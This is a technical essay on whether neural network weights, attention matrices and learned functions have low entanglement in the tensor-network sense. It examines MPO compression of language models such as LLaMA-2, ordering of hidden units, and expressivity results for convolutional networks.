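A small network can show how much these candidates differ. Suppose it has 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to recognise palindromes, sequences that are the same forwards and backwards. Hidden unit i computes xᵢ − x₃₃₋ᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero. The output unit subtracts the sum of the hidden units from 1 and again replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 1 for a palindrome and 0 otherwise.

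The first weight matrix has 1 on one diagonal and −1 on the other. If we number the units from 0 to 31, each unit's partner has the opposite value in all five binary digits. The matrix is therefore a difference of two simple products, and an MPO of bond dimension 2 represents it exactly. By contrast, the function's table has the maximum possible entanglement at the middle cut, because each of the 65,536 possible first halves goes with exactly one second half. The 65,536 singular values are therefore all equal, and the entropy is 16 log 2, or about 11.1. Conversely, setting all the output weights to zero makes the function constant, however complicated the first layer is.

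Entanglement also differs between arrays in trained models. Chen and colleagues found volume-law entropy in the weight changes from fine-tuning, but much lower, roughly logarithmic entropy in the attention matrices that the same models computed. Anyone who says a network has low entanglement therefore has to say which array they mean.

### Hidden units have no positions

Hidden units, unlike the spins in a magnet, usually have no positions that would fix their order in a chain. Consider two weight matrices with a non-linear function f between them, where f acts on every entry separately, and let P be a matrix that puts the entries of a vector into a different order. Then

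(W₂P⁻¹) f(PW₁x) = W₂P⁻¹P f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

Reordering the rows of W₁, and the columns of W₂ to match, does not change the function. In the smallest GPT-2, each layer of this type has 3,072 hidden units, which can be ordered in about 10⁹³⁸¹ ways. Training starts from random weights, so there is usually no reason to prefer the order it produces.

Gauge-invariant quantities were enough to classify phases of matter, but they aren't enough here, because reordering the units can change even the bond dimensions without changing what the network does. The exception is the cut that separates all the row digits from all the column digits. The matrix at this cut is the original weight matrix, and reordering its rows or columns doesn't change its singular values.

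### Three worked examples

The first example uses 20 spins in ten entangled pairs, each in an equal superposition of both spins up and both spins down. When partners sit side by side, a bond dimension of 2 is enough, and 80 numbers describe the whole state. If the first spin is instead paired with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, the bond dimension doubles with each step towards the middle, where it reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The matrix product state then takes about 2.8 million numbers, over twice as many as the full list of 1,048,576 amplitudes.

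Apart from an overall factor, the second state is the table of values of a function that recognises 20-bit palindromes. Ordering the inputs as first, last, second, second-last and so on would reduce its largest bond dimension to 2, and the same reordering works for the 32-input network.

For the second example, take the identity matrix with 2ⁿ rows and columns. It has full rank and all its singular values are 1, so an ordinary SVD can't compress it at all. An entry is 1 if the row number equals the column number, which means that every binary digit of one equals the corresponding digit of the other:

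I(i, j) = δ(i₁, j₁) δ(i₂, j₂) ⋯ δ(iₙ, jₙ)

Here δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The matrix is a product with one factor per site, so its MPO bond dimension is 1 and it can be stored with 4n numbers.

A random reordering of the rows almost always raises the bond dimension above 1. The only reorderings that keep it at 1 are the 2ⁿ that flip the same binary digits in every row number. For an 8 by 8 matrix, that is 8 of the 40,320 possible reorderings. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a random reordering typically raises the bond dimension in the middle from 1 to more than 500, although the matrix's rank and singular values don't change.

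The third example is a matrix of rank one, with entries uᵢvⱼ for two generic vectors u and v. An ordinary factorisation stores only u and v. But a generic vector, reshaped into n two-valued sites, has the largest possible bond dimension at every cut. Each cut of an MPO divides both u and v, so their bond dimensions multiply. With 1,024 rows and columns, each vector has bond dimension 2⁵ = 32 at the middle cut, so the MPO has bond dimension 32 × 32 = 1,024 there, the maximum for any matrix of this size.

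| 1,024 by 1,024 matrix | Ordinary rank | MPO bond dimension at the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1,024 | 1 |
| Identity with its rows shuffled | 1,024 | Typically over 500 |
| Product of two generic vectors | 1 | 1,024 |

Hamreras and colleagues note that MPO bond dimensions are "not directly related" to the rank of the matrix. Rank is the number of independent directions the layer passes on. The MPO bond dimension measures how strongly the weights' coarse positions in the matrix are related to their fine positions, which depends on the order in which the units are listed.

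### Searching for a good order

A reasonable reply is that one can look for a good order, or for a better shape of network than a chain. Quantum chemists have done this for years, because the orbitals of a molecule (the states that its electrons can occupy) don't lie on a line either. They usually start from the mutual information between two sites:

Iᵢⱼ = Sᵢ + Sⱼ − Sᵢⱼ

Sᵢ is the entropy between site i and everything else, and Sᵢⱼ is the entropy between the pair and everything else. *On the Ordering of Sites in the Density Matrix Renormalization Group* (2021) explains that these are practical to use because Sᵢ and Sᵢⱼ involve only one or two sites, whereas the entropies of long blocks, which matter most, can take exponentially long to compute. A good order puts sites with high mutual information close together. In *Quantum information analysis of electronic states at different molecular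 structures* (2010), a score that penalises mutual information between distant orbitals fell from 821.4 when the orbitals were ordered by energy to 134.1 in an optimised order.

Acharya and colleagues use the same idea for data. They estimate the mutual information wᵢⱼ between every two variables and look for the order that minimises the sum of wᵢⱼ times the squared distance between their positions. Finding the exact best order is probably infeasible for many variables, so they let the positions be real numbers with mean zero and squares summing to one. The best solution is then an eigenvector of a matrix built from the w's, and sorting its entries gives the order. On three small datasets, the resulting order beat random orders in more than 99% of 1,000 trials. On one of these datasets, tiny images made up only of complete rows or columns, the randomly ordered models learned almost nothing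 at any bond dimension tested.

But pairwise information can miss dependence among three or more bits. If 30 bits form ten groups of three, and each group always contains an even number of ones, then any two bits are independent. Every w is therefore zero, so the w's can't be used to tell which bits belong together. Yet an order that scatters the groups can need a bond dimension of 2¹⁰.

A better order doesn't always have lower entropy, either. *SWAP-Network Routing and Spectral Qubit Ordering for MPS Imaginary-Time Optimization* (2025) used chains with bond dimension 128 to choose investment portfolios. The orders that led to the best portfolios had substantially more entanglement during the search than a shuffled order did. A chain with a poor order and a limited bond dimension may have low entropy because it never builds up the correlations it needs.

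Some of the four arrays have a natural order. Sound samples are ordered in time and tokens are ordered in a text. Pixels have positions, but these don't always fit a chain. Valverde and colleagues note that flattening an image into a vector keeps horizontal neighbours together but separates vertical ones. If the image is 28 pixels wide, each pixel is 28 places from the one below it in the resulting vector. The best models for text are not local, despite its order, and Alexander and colleagues leave open which divisions of a text have low entanglement.

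Alexander and colleagues also tested how much of a natural order a search can recover. Their method splits the features into two equal groups with as little dependence between them as possible, splits each group again, and continues down to single features. Finding the split with the lowest entanglement is too slow, so they use correlations instead. Even then each split is an NP-hard problem, for which good approximate methods exist. They shuffled the 2,048 samples of short recordings of spoken words and trained three kinds of network that combine nearby inputs first:

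| Test accuracy | Original order | Shuffled | Rearranged by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 59.8% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| S4, a recurrent network | 69.6% | 9.4% | 30.1% |
| Local attention | 48.1% | 7.8% | 12.9% |

The search recovered between about an eighth and a third of the lost accuracy. Alexander and colleagues suspect that other properties of sound, such as patterns that stay the same when they move in time, explain part of the remaining gap. The method also helped on tables of data whose columns had no meaningful order.

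Weights have no original order to recover. *TQCompressor* (Abronin, Naumov and colleagues, 2024) reorders the rows and columns of GPT-2's weight matrices before approximating each matrix by a product A ⊗ B of two smaller ones, which is an MPO with two sites and bond dimension 1. The method alternates between two steps. With the order fixed, an SVD gives the best A and B. With A and B fixed, the method matches the rows of the weight matrix to the rows of A ⊗ B to minimise the total difference, then does the same for the columns. The paper reports better results than the same factorisation gives without reordering. The procedure starts from random matrices and can settle on an order that is decent but not the best.

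Koike-Akino, Liu and Wang (2026), in *EinSort*, go further and move individual weights. Their smallest example is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which has singular values 3 and 1. Swapping the entries of the second row makes the two rows identical, so the matrix has rank one. When they sorted all the entries of a weight matrix from the language model Qwen3-0.6B by size, the result was also close to rank one. But sorting individual weights isn't a symmetry of the network, so one has to store their original positions and put them back before using the matrix. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, storing the positions takes about 18.6 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits usually used for the weight itself. In practice, Koike-Akino and colleagues therefore use partial sorting, which needs less storage.

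They also prove that sorting has a similar effect on random numbers. If the entries are independent and uniformly distributed, a large matrix has approximately rank three or less after sorting. Low rank after a full sort is therefore not evidence that training produced any structure, because most of the information has moved into the record of the order. Reordering whole rows and columns can move far less information, since storing both orders takes less than 0.02 bits per weight. Even so, a fair test must search for a good order in a random matrix in the same way as in the trained one.

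## Are trained weights low in entanglement, and do they compress?

Chen and colleagues made the most direct measurements of entanglement in a language model, using two Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured it in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights and in the attention matrices that the fine-tuned models compute. They did not measure the pretrained weights, and they leave pretraining to future work. The evidence about pretrained weights is less direct, and comes from engineers who rewrite weight matrices as short chains and test how well the model still works.

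### The changes made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

If W₀ is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, B is 2,048 × r and A is r × 2,048. The update ΔW = (α/r) B A, where α sets the size of the update, therefore has rank at most r. The full matrix has 4.2 million numbers to train, compared with about 1.05 million for A and B together when r = 256 and fewer than 33,000 when r = 8.

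Chen and colleagues studied two matrices in each attention layer. The query matrix W_Q helps determine which other positions a position takes information from, and the value matrix W_V helps determine what that information is. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples of instruction following, with r = 256 for LoRA. They turned each update into a chain of binary digits, as described in the previous section, and computed the entropy at every cut. The chain for the query matrix has 21 cuts.

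Their benchmark is a matrix of the same size filled with independent random numbers. Its entropy closely follows Page's formula for random states. It rises by almost log 2 per site to about 7.1 in the middle, where the maximum is log 2,048 ≈ 7.6, then falls in the same way. When they truncated the random matrix's chain to a bond dimension of 32, the entropy leveled off at about log 32 ≈ 3.5. This plateau looks just like an area law, so anyone measuring entropies has to compute them before truncating.

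The fine-tuning updates look far more like the random matrix than like the ground state of a magnet. Their entropy grows in proportion to the number of sites (a volume law), except for a dip around the middle that Chen and colleagues call the "entanglement valley".

For LoRA, the dip follows from the method. The middle cut separates the row digits (the layer's outputs) from the column digits (its inputs), so the entropy there can't exceed the logarithm of the ordinary rank of ΔW. The query matrix's update has rank at most 256 out of a possible 2,048, so its entropy at that cut is at most log 256 ≈ 5.5. Moving the cut by one site can at most double the rank, which raises the limit to log 512 ≈ 6.2. Any rank-256 update that is otherwise close to random will therefore have a dip, trained or not. Chen and colleagues argue much the same for random A and B.

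Full fine-tuning has no such limit on rank, yet its updates also start out with a valley. Training gradually fills the valley in, and by the end it has almost disappeared from the value matrix but is still clear in the query matrix. One likely cause of the valley is that each token in a batch contributes a rank-one matrix to the gradient, and in ordinary text many of these matrices point in similar directions. The pattern is a real finding about training, but at the middle cut a plain SVD of the update would have shown it without any chain.

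The volume law at the other cuts makes matrix product states inefficient, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of compression. A generic update of rank 256, written exactly as a chain of 22 sites, takes about 2.3 million numbers, more than twice as many as B and A together. The excess is all gauge freedom, so the chain format gains nothing here. LoRA saves memory because its updates have low rank, but low rank doesn't keep the bond dimensions low, just as it didn't for the previous section's product of two generic vectors.

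Chen and colleagues conclude that LoRA is "fundamentally unable to represent the full entanglement" of full fine-tuning. This doesn't seem to hurt performance much, because the two methods reach about the same test loss when each has a suitable learning rate. Within LoRA, changing α alters the entropy profile considerably, but α = 1 and α = 64 end at roughly the same loss. At the start of training, the entropy increases with the rank r, but after 1,000 steps, raising r beyond a moderate value no longer increases it. The entropy of an update evidently depends on the training settings, but it is a poor guide to how well the resulting model works.

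The updates can also have high entropy without being random. Chen and colleagues compared the singular values at each cut with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes large random matrices. The trained updates' singular values deviate from it even at cuts where the entropy is close to the maximum, so training has left some structure that barely lowers the entropy.

### Attention matrices

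For a text of T tokens, each head in an attention layer computes its own T × T attention matrix A. Entry (i, j) is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. The softmax function produces these shares, so they are never negative and each row adds up to one. In Llama, as in most language models, a causal mask also sets entry (i, j) to zero whenever j comes after i, so that no position can use information from later in the text.

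For texts of 1,024 tokens, the entropies of these matrices are far below the maximum in most of the heads that Chen and colleagues show. They grow roughly logarithmically with distance from the end of the chain and flatten near the middle. They barely change during fine-tuning or when α varies over a moderate range. They remain stable even at α = 512, but at α = 4,096 several heads become much more entangled. The results are the same for the 8-billion-parameter model and for a second dataset of reasoning problems.

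To explain the low entropy, Chen and colleagues split the attention matrix into two parts:

A = (1/T) 1 1ᵀ + A⊥

The first part is uniform attention, in which every entry is 1/T. It has rank one and its singular value is 1. The second part is the remainder. They assume that the remainder behaves like a large random matrix, with T singular values of order 1/√T whose squares add up to σ². The uniform part then has a share 1/(1 + σ²) of the total weight, while the other share, σ²/(1 + σ²), is spread thinly over about T terms. A share spread evenly over T terms contributes log T per unit of weight, which gives

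S ≈ [σ²/(1 + σ²)] log T + constant

For σ = 1 and 1,024 tokens this comes to about 3.9, where the maximum is about 6.9.

The assumption describes attention with random weights and token vectors at right angles to one another, which is closer to a model before training than to the Llama models Chen and colleagues measured. They also compare the formula with the logarithmic growth of entropy at a phase transition and call it an area law with a logarithmic correction. In physics, though, the logarithm is of the number of sites. Their chain for a T by T matrix has 2 log₂ T sites, so an entropy proportional to log T grows in proportion to the number of sites, which is a volume law by the standard they apply to the weight updates. The entropy of a completely random matrix is also logarithmic in T, at about log T − ½. Attention differs in this formula because its coefficient of log T is always less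 than 1.

The coefficient is small when the uniform part dominates. Under the formula's assumptions, subtracting that part leaves a remainder almost as entangled as a random matrix. Low entropy at the middle cut could therefore mean only that a head spreads its attention widely.

The causal mask also affects the entropy. If a head attends equally from each position to itself and all earlier positions, row i of its attention matrix has i entries of 1/i. Without the mask, the matrix would have rank one and entropy zero. With the mask, the entropy for 1,024 tokens is about 2.0, which is still low, although the head ignores the content of the text. Chen and colleagues tested the mask's effect by recomputing the attention matrices without it. The entropy rose substantially in some heads and hardly changed in others. The models were trained with the mask, though, so they never use the unmasked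 matrices.

Low entropy is also a strange measure of simplicity here, because two attention patterns that each take one sentence to describe can have the lowest and highest possible entropy. The entropy is zero if every position attends only to the first token, but if every position attends only to itself, A is the identity matrix and its entropy at the middle cut is log T, the highest possible.

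Chen and colleagues' main result is that different weight updates lead to similar attention entropies, which they call "no-hair", a term from black hole physics. They suggest that attention smooths out the differences between the updates. A simpler possibility is that all the runs share the same pretrained weights W₀ and fine-tuning changes the attention patterns only slightly. Two attention matrices can also have the same entropy without resembling each other.

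### Replacing a layer with a matrix product operator

Compression tests the pretrained weights more directly. To put a weight matrix into the form of a matrix product operator (MPO), we split the input size into factors I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ and the output size into J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ, and give site k one factor of each. We then run through the chain with one SVD per bond, as for a wave function, and keep at most D singular values each time. The number of parameters left is

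N = I₁J₁D + (I₂J₂ + … + Iₙ₋₁Jₙ₋₁)D² + IₙJₙD

This saves parameters only if D is small enough. *CompactifAI* (Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a 216 by 216 matrix, which has 46,656 entries. A chain of three sites, each with an input and an output index of size 6, has 36D² + 72D parameters. An exact copy of a generic matrix needs D = 36, which gives 49,248 parameters, slightly more than the matrix itself. D has to be about 10 to reduce the matrix to a tenth of its original size.

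Each SVD is optimal on its own, but Valverde and colleagues point out that the resulting chain is not always the best one with those bond dimensions. Sweeping back and forth along the chain can improve it.

*Tensorizing neural networks* (Novikov and colleagues, 2015) brought this format to neural network layers. *Compressing deep neural networks by matrix product operators* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) tested it on five standard image classifiers. The simplest has two layers and reads handwritten digits. Its first weight matrix connects 784 pixels to 256 hidden units. Splitting 784 into 4 × 7 × 7 × 4 and 256 into 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 gives the layer 14,848 parameters at D = 16, instead of 200,704. At that bond dimension the network was as accurate as the original, which gets about 98.4% of digits right. Accuracy was still very good at D = 2, where the two layers have only 1,024 parameters in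 total.

The larger networks had higher compression ratios. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the 16-layer VGG network scored 93.1% in its usual form and 93.8% with MPOs. The MPOs had about one two-thousandth as many parameters as the layers they replaced, though the other convolutional layers stayed as they were. Gao and colleagues expected low bond dimensions to be enough because nearby pixels are correlated and distant ones much less so.

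But Gao and colleagues trained their chains from a random start and never decomposed a trained matrix. Their results show that good networks with low bond dimension exist and that ordinary training can find them, but not that ordinary networks are close to having this form. They also say that they chose the factors for convenience, and that other choices should give almost the same accuracy if the network is large enough for the task. If the chain had matched an existing structure, the choice should have mattered more.

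For convolutional layers, engineers more often use other tensor formats. A convolution applies the same small array of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. The Tucker decomposition writes a kernel as a smaller core tensor multiplied by one matrix along each of its indices. According to *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, kernels from trained networks often have low rank in this format, even though the networks weren't trained for it. Kernels are a favourable case because some of their indices are spatial positions.

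The same paper describes work that puts the embedding table of GPT models, which stores one vector per token in the vocabulary, into MPO form. In the smallest GPT-2, this table holds about 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of the model. Its rows have no spatial order. The number of rows is also hard to split into small factors, since 50,257 factors only into 29 × 1,733, so one would normally pad the table with empty rows first.

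### Compressing a language model

Tomut and colleagues made the best-known attempt on a large language model. They compressed LLaMA-2 7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, by replacing weight matrices in its attention and feed-forward layers with MPOs. Their headline figure is a 93% reduction in memory. It combines the MPOs with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and the paper's own tables make it possible to separate the two:

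| Version of LLaMA-2 7B | Size | Parameters | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 27.1 GB | 7 billion | 46.4 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| 8-bit | 6.8 GB | 7 billion | 46.0 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| 4-bit | 3.4 GB | 7 billion | 45.5 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| MPOs, 16-bit | 4.1 GB | 2.1 billion | 45.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 18.3 | 22.6 |
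| MPOs, mixed precision | 2.1 GB | 2.1 billion | 44.2 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 18.1 | 17.7 |

The last five columns show the percentage of correct answers on tests of exam knowledge, common sense, reading, trivia and school mathematics. The model shrinks from 27.1 GB to 2.1 GB, a factor of about 13. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 gives a factor of 2, the MPOs give 3.3, and storing the layers without MPOs in 4 bits gives nearly another 2. Lower precision therefore contributes slightly more to the reduction than the MPOs do.

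Quantization alone does well by comparison. The 4-bit model is smaller than the 16-bit model with MPOs and scores higher on four of the five tests. In mathematics, the smallest model loses more than the "2% - 3%" given in the paper's abstract, with its score falling from 23.1 to 17.7, nearly a quarter. On eight graphics processors, however, Tomut and colleagues found that the models with MPOs ran about 25% faster than the original and trained in half the time, while the 4-bit model ran 13% slower. They attribute the speedup to having fewer parameters to move between processors.

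Storing the original matrix takes memory quadratic in the number of neurons, not exponential as Tomut and colleagues write, so MPOs have to be judged against other ways of shrinking the matrix.

Every author lists Multiverse Computing as an affiliation, and the company's compression product is called CompactifAI. According to the paper, the method works alongside quantization, pruning and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). A model the company has compressed is therefore evidence of low entanglement only if it is clear how much of the reduction came from tensor decomposition.

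Before compressing the whole model, Tomut and colleagues compressed individual layers to see how much the exam score dropped. They advise against reducing layers near the input below half their size, because those layers were sensitive to compression. From the middle of the network onwards, many layers could shrink to a tenth of their size without lowering the score much. They left the last feed-forward matrix in each block out of the compression because it was more sensitive than the rest.

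This looks like evidence of low entanglement in the later layers, but it also agrees, as they point out, with earlier findings that the deeper layers contribute little to performance. A model that works nearly as well without a layer will also work nearly as well with a bad approximation of it. Distinguishing low entanglement from an unimportant layer would require measuring the discarded weight at each bond as well as the test score.

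In *Minima*, a newer paper from another company, Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026) compressed Qwen3-32B with a mixture of tensor trains, Tucker decompositions and tensor rings (chains whose ends join up). They trained a small network to predict which parts of the weight matrices would tolerate compression. The compressed model has 35 to 40% fewer parameters, a reduction by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 3.3 for CompactifAI. Its accuracy on common benchmarks stays within one percentage point of the original. They also warn that a naive implementation of such layers can be slower than an ordinary matrix, even if it does less arithmetic. To avoid this, they wrote special code for graphics processors, which, together with the smaller weights, raised the speed from about 40 to 50 tokens per second. A separate technique, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check, raised it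 to 75.

### Compressing without low entanglement

The natural baseline for an MPO is a plain SVD of the weight matrix, and the two can be compared fairly at equal size. The query matrices in LLaMA-2 7B, for example, have 4,096 rows and columns, so keeping χ terms of the SVD takes 8,192χ numbers. A two-site MPO starts by writing each row and column number as two digits in base 64. The two first digits together give the row in a new matrix, and the two second digits give the column. The new matrix is also 4,096 by 4,096 and has the same entries in different places. Keeping χ terms of its SVD gives the MPO, which also takes 8,192χ numbers.

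The two methods can therefore be compared fairly. At 30% of the original size, χ is about 614, and both methods would keep about 43% of the squared weight of a matrix with random entries. A trained matrix that keeps much more than that in the first arrangement has low ordinary rank, and one that keeps much more in the second has low entanglement between coarse and fine positions. The CompactifAI paper compares its models only with quantized ones, not with models compressed to the same size by plain SVD or pruning.

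Pruning removes individual weights, units or whole layers on the assumption that the network doesn't need them. It doesn't show how the remaining weights relate to one another. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* itself notes that engineers can often remove many layers of a language model with little or no loss of performance. A heavily pruned matrix can still be highly entangled, like the shuffled identity matrix of the previous section, which has only one non-zero entry in each row.

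Low-precision weights are a clearer counterexample, since rounding weights saves memory without reducing entanglement. A matrix of random plus and minus ones needs only one bit per entry but has practically the same entropies as a matrix of random decimals, because the Marchenko–Pastur distribution applies to both.

Rounding each weight to one of two or three values can make a model much smaller. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). PrismML released a 3.9 GB version in which every weight is −1 or +1, apart from scaling factors that groups of weights share. A successor from September 2026 also allows zero and takes up 5.9 GB, at 1.76 bits per weight. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports an average benchmark score of 83.9 for this successor, compared with 85.4 for Qwen3.8 27B, the model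 it comes from. It keeps 98.2% of Qwen's score at about a ninth of the size, without using a tensor network.

The average hid considerable damage, however. In November, PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* gave results for both models on tasks that take many steps, along with those of a new version of the same size:

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
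| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working in a command line) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programming problems) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

All five tests of CompactifAI use short questions, which are a lenient test of compression because small errors can add up over a long task. PrismML sells its expertise too, and a 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 may respond to compression differently from LLaMA-2 7B, so we can't rank the methods by comparing the two sets of figures. The figures do show that a trained network can shrink a great deal for reasons unrelated to entanglement. Successful compression with MPOs is therefore weak evidence that the original weights had low entanglement.

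### Does retraining create the structure?

CompactifAI and Minima both retrain the model after truncating it, which both papers call "healing". Tomut and colleagues say they need this step because they truncate each layer separately, without considering how the errors combine in the rest of the network. They retrained for less than one pass through general chat datasets. One figure caption refers to healing on exam data from MMLU, which would be a problem because MMLU is also one of the tests, but the main text mentions only the chat datasets. Kozyrev and Maiboroda retrained for a few thousand steps on general text and a small set of downstream tasks, with the option of also training the compressed model to imitate the original.

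All the scores for whole MPO models in the CompactifAI paper were measured after this step. They show that a good network exists with those bond dimensions and that training can reach it from the truncated weights, but the original weights may have been far from it. Gao and colleagues had already shown that training can produce such networks from scratch. Similarly, Chen and colleagues replaced LoRA's matrix A with a chain of two tensors, fine-tuned in that format, and reached about the same test loss as ordinary LoRA. In both studies, the researchers chose the bond dimension in advance and trained the network with it fixed.

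However, healing is very short. Less than one pass through a few chat datasets could not teach a random network nearly as much as LLaMA-2 learned from its original training on more than two trillion tokens, so most of what the compressed model can do must have survived the truncation in some form. This is an argument for some redundancy in the weights, but it would apply equally to a model truncated with a plain SVD and then healed.

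Scores from immediately after truncation would help settle this. So would a test that reorders hidden units, which changes the MPO bond dimensions but not the function the network computes. One could compress a shuffled and an unshuffled copy of the same model to the same size, heal both on the same data and compare them. If they recover equally well, the order-dependent correlations that an MPO is supposed to capture did not help the model recover. There is some reason to expect a difference, since Abronin and colleagues got better results on GPT-2 when they searched for a good order before factorising. But that order came from their search, and the one left by training was worse.

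## How entangled are the functions that networks compute and the data they learn?

The entropy of a weight matrix depends on the order of its units, which is arbitrary. The function that a network computes has a natural order, because its sites are the inputs, and pixels and words come with positions. But the table of a function with 1,024 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, too many to decompose numerically. Most of what we know about these tables comes from theorems about what a given type of network can represent, and from measurements on the data that networks learn from.

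### A convolutional network as one large tensor

Convolutional networks follow many of their convolutions with pooling, which merges the values in each small window into one. Pooling usually takes the maximum or the average. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, took the product instead:

1. Divide the input into N patches x₁, …, x_N and apply the same M functions to each. Call the results F(1, x) to F(M, x).
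2. At each position, form several weighted sums of these numbers, called channels.
3. In each pooling window, multiply the values of each channel together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one position is left, then take a final weighted sum.

The later steps contain nothing but sums and products, so one can multiply everything out:

h(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ A(d₁, …, d_N) F(d₁, x₁) ⋯ F(d_N, x_N)

The sum runs over all values of the indices. A is a tensor with one index per patch, and the network's weights determine all of its Mᴺ entries. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels with a patch around every pixel, N is 1,024.

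The network is therefore a compressed form of A, and its architecture determines how A is compressed. If a single hidden layer pools all positions at once, A is a sum of product states, one per channel. If many layers each pool over small windows, the small tensors form a tree. Cohen and colleagues proved that for almost every choice of weights in a deep tree network of moderate size, a network with one hidden layer would need exponentially many channels even to approximate the same function.

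Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, then asked how much interaction these networks can model between two groups of patches, I and J. They used the separation rank, which is the smallest R for which

h = g₁(x_I) g′₁(x_J) + … + g_R(x_I) g′_R(x_J)

where every g depends only on the patches in I and every g′ only on those in J. As long as the M functions in step 1 are linearly independent, this equals the rank of A at the cut between I and J. A function with separation rank one can't check whether the two groups fit together. Recognising 32-bit palindromes, which means checking the second half against the first, takes a separation rank of 65,536.

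The highest rank a network can reach depends strongly on the cut. With 2 by 2 pooling windows, the network can reach a rank of at least min(r₀, M)ˢ across a cut that splits S of the windows in the first layer, where r₀ is the number of channels in that layer. A checkerboard cut splits all 256 windows of a 32 by 32 image, so two channels and M = 2 are enough for a rank of 2²⁵⁶. Between the top and bottom halves, however, the rank can't exceed the number of channels in the last hidden layer. Square windows therefore suit photographs, in which neighbouring pixels depend on one another most. Windows that pool each pixel with its mirror image would suit symmetric images better.

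Cohen and Shashua also show that almost every choice of weights reaches the maximum rank for its architecture. But the rank counts every non-zero singular value, however small, so a network with maximum rank can still have low entanglement entropy.

The theorems apply to product pooling, which few people use. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (Cohen, Sharir and colleagues, 2017) describes how to adapt the mathematics to more common non-linear functions.

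### Reusing intermediate results

In these networks the pooling windows don't overlap, so each intermediate value contributes to only one window in the next layer. Levine, Sharir and colleagues note in *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) that this limits the entropy to logarithmic growth on a line and to an area law on a grid. They also discuss recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time and update a vector of R hidden units. If the update is the elementwise product of a linear map of the old vector and a linear map of the new input, the function is exactly a matrix product state with bond dimension R, so its entropy is at most log R at any cut between earlier and later inputs.

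Practical networks reuse their intermediate results. Convolutional windows usually overlap, and a recurrent network with several layers passes each layer's vector both to the next layer and to the next time step. A tensor network can't copy a vector like this, because no fixed tensor turns every vector v into v ⊗ v. Summing v against a fixed tensor is linear, so doubling v doubles the result, but it makes v ⊗ v four times as large. Levine and colleagues instead supply several copies of each input and recompute the shared part every time it is needed, which makes the equivalent tensor network much larger than the neural network.

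They prove that reuse greatly increases the possible entanglement. Take a region of α by α sites on a grid, and a convolutional network with L layers and overlapping windows of K by K. For some choice of weights, the entropy between the region and the rest is at least of order

min(α², L K α)

This is a volume law as long as α is below LK. With 20 layers and windows of 5 by 5, LK is 100. The number of weights is proportional to LK², so it grows only as the square root of the number of sites. A matrix product state with a fixed bond dimension χ can't follow a volume law. If its chain winds through the grid row by row, it crosses the region's boundary at most 2α times, and each crossing adds at most log χ, so the entropy is at most 2α log χ. Levine and colleagues prove the volume law with weights that pair sites inside the region with sites outside it, much like the entangled pairs of spins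 in earlier examples.

Levine and colleagues prove that in deep recurrent networks the entropy can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of a block's length. This lower bound is more than a single-layer network allows, but it is far below a volume law and weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

### Highly entangled states in small networks

Physicists use networks to store wave functions for this reason. Carleo and Troyer (2017), in *Solving the quantum many-body problem with artificial neural networks*, used a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of hidden units. Leaving out a few optional terms and a constant factor, its amplitudes are

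ψ(s₁, …, sₙ) = cosh(θ₁) cosh(θ₂) ⋯ cosh(θₘ), with θⱼ = W₁ⱼ s₁ + … + Wₙⱼ sₙ

Each spin s is +1 or −1, and the weights can be complex numbers. Suppose hidden unit j has weight iπ/4 for one spin, −iπ/4 for another and zero for all the others. Its factor is then cos(0) = 1 if the two spins agree and cos(π/2) = 0 if they don't, so the two spins form a maximally entangled pair. With 50 non-zero weights, 25 hidden units can create 25 such pairs, however far apart the two spins in each pair are. If every pair has one spin in each half of the row, a matrix product state needs a bond dimension of 2²⁵.

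In *Quantum entanglement in neural network states*, Deng, Li and Das Sarma (2017) proved that restricted Boltzmann machine states obey an area law if each hidden unit connects only to nearby spins. With long-range connections, they can have volume-law entropy even if the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the number of spins.

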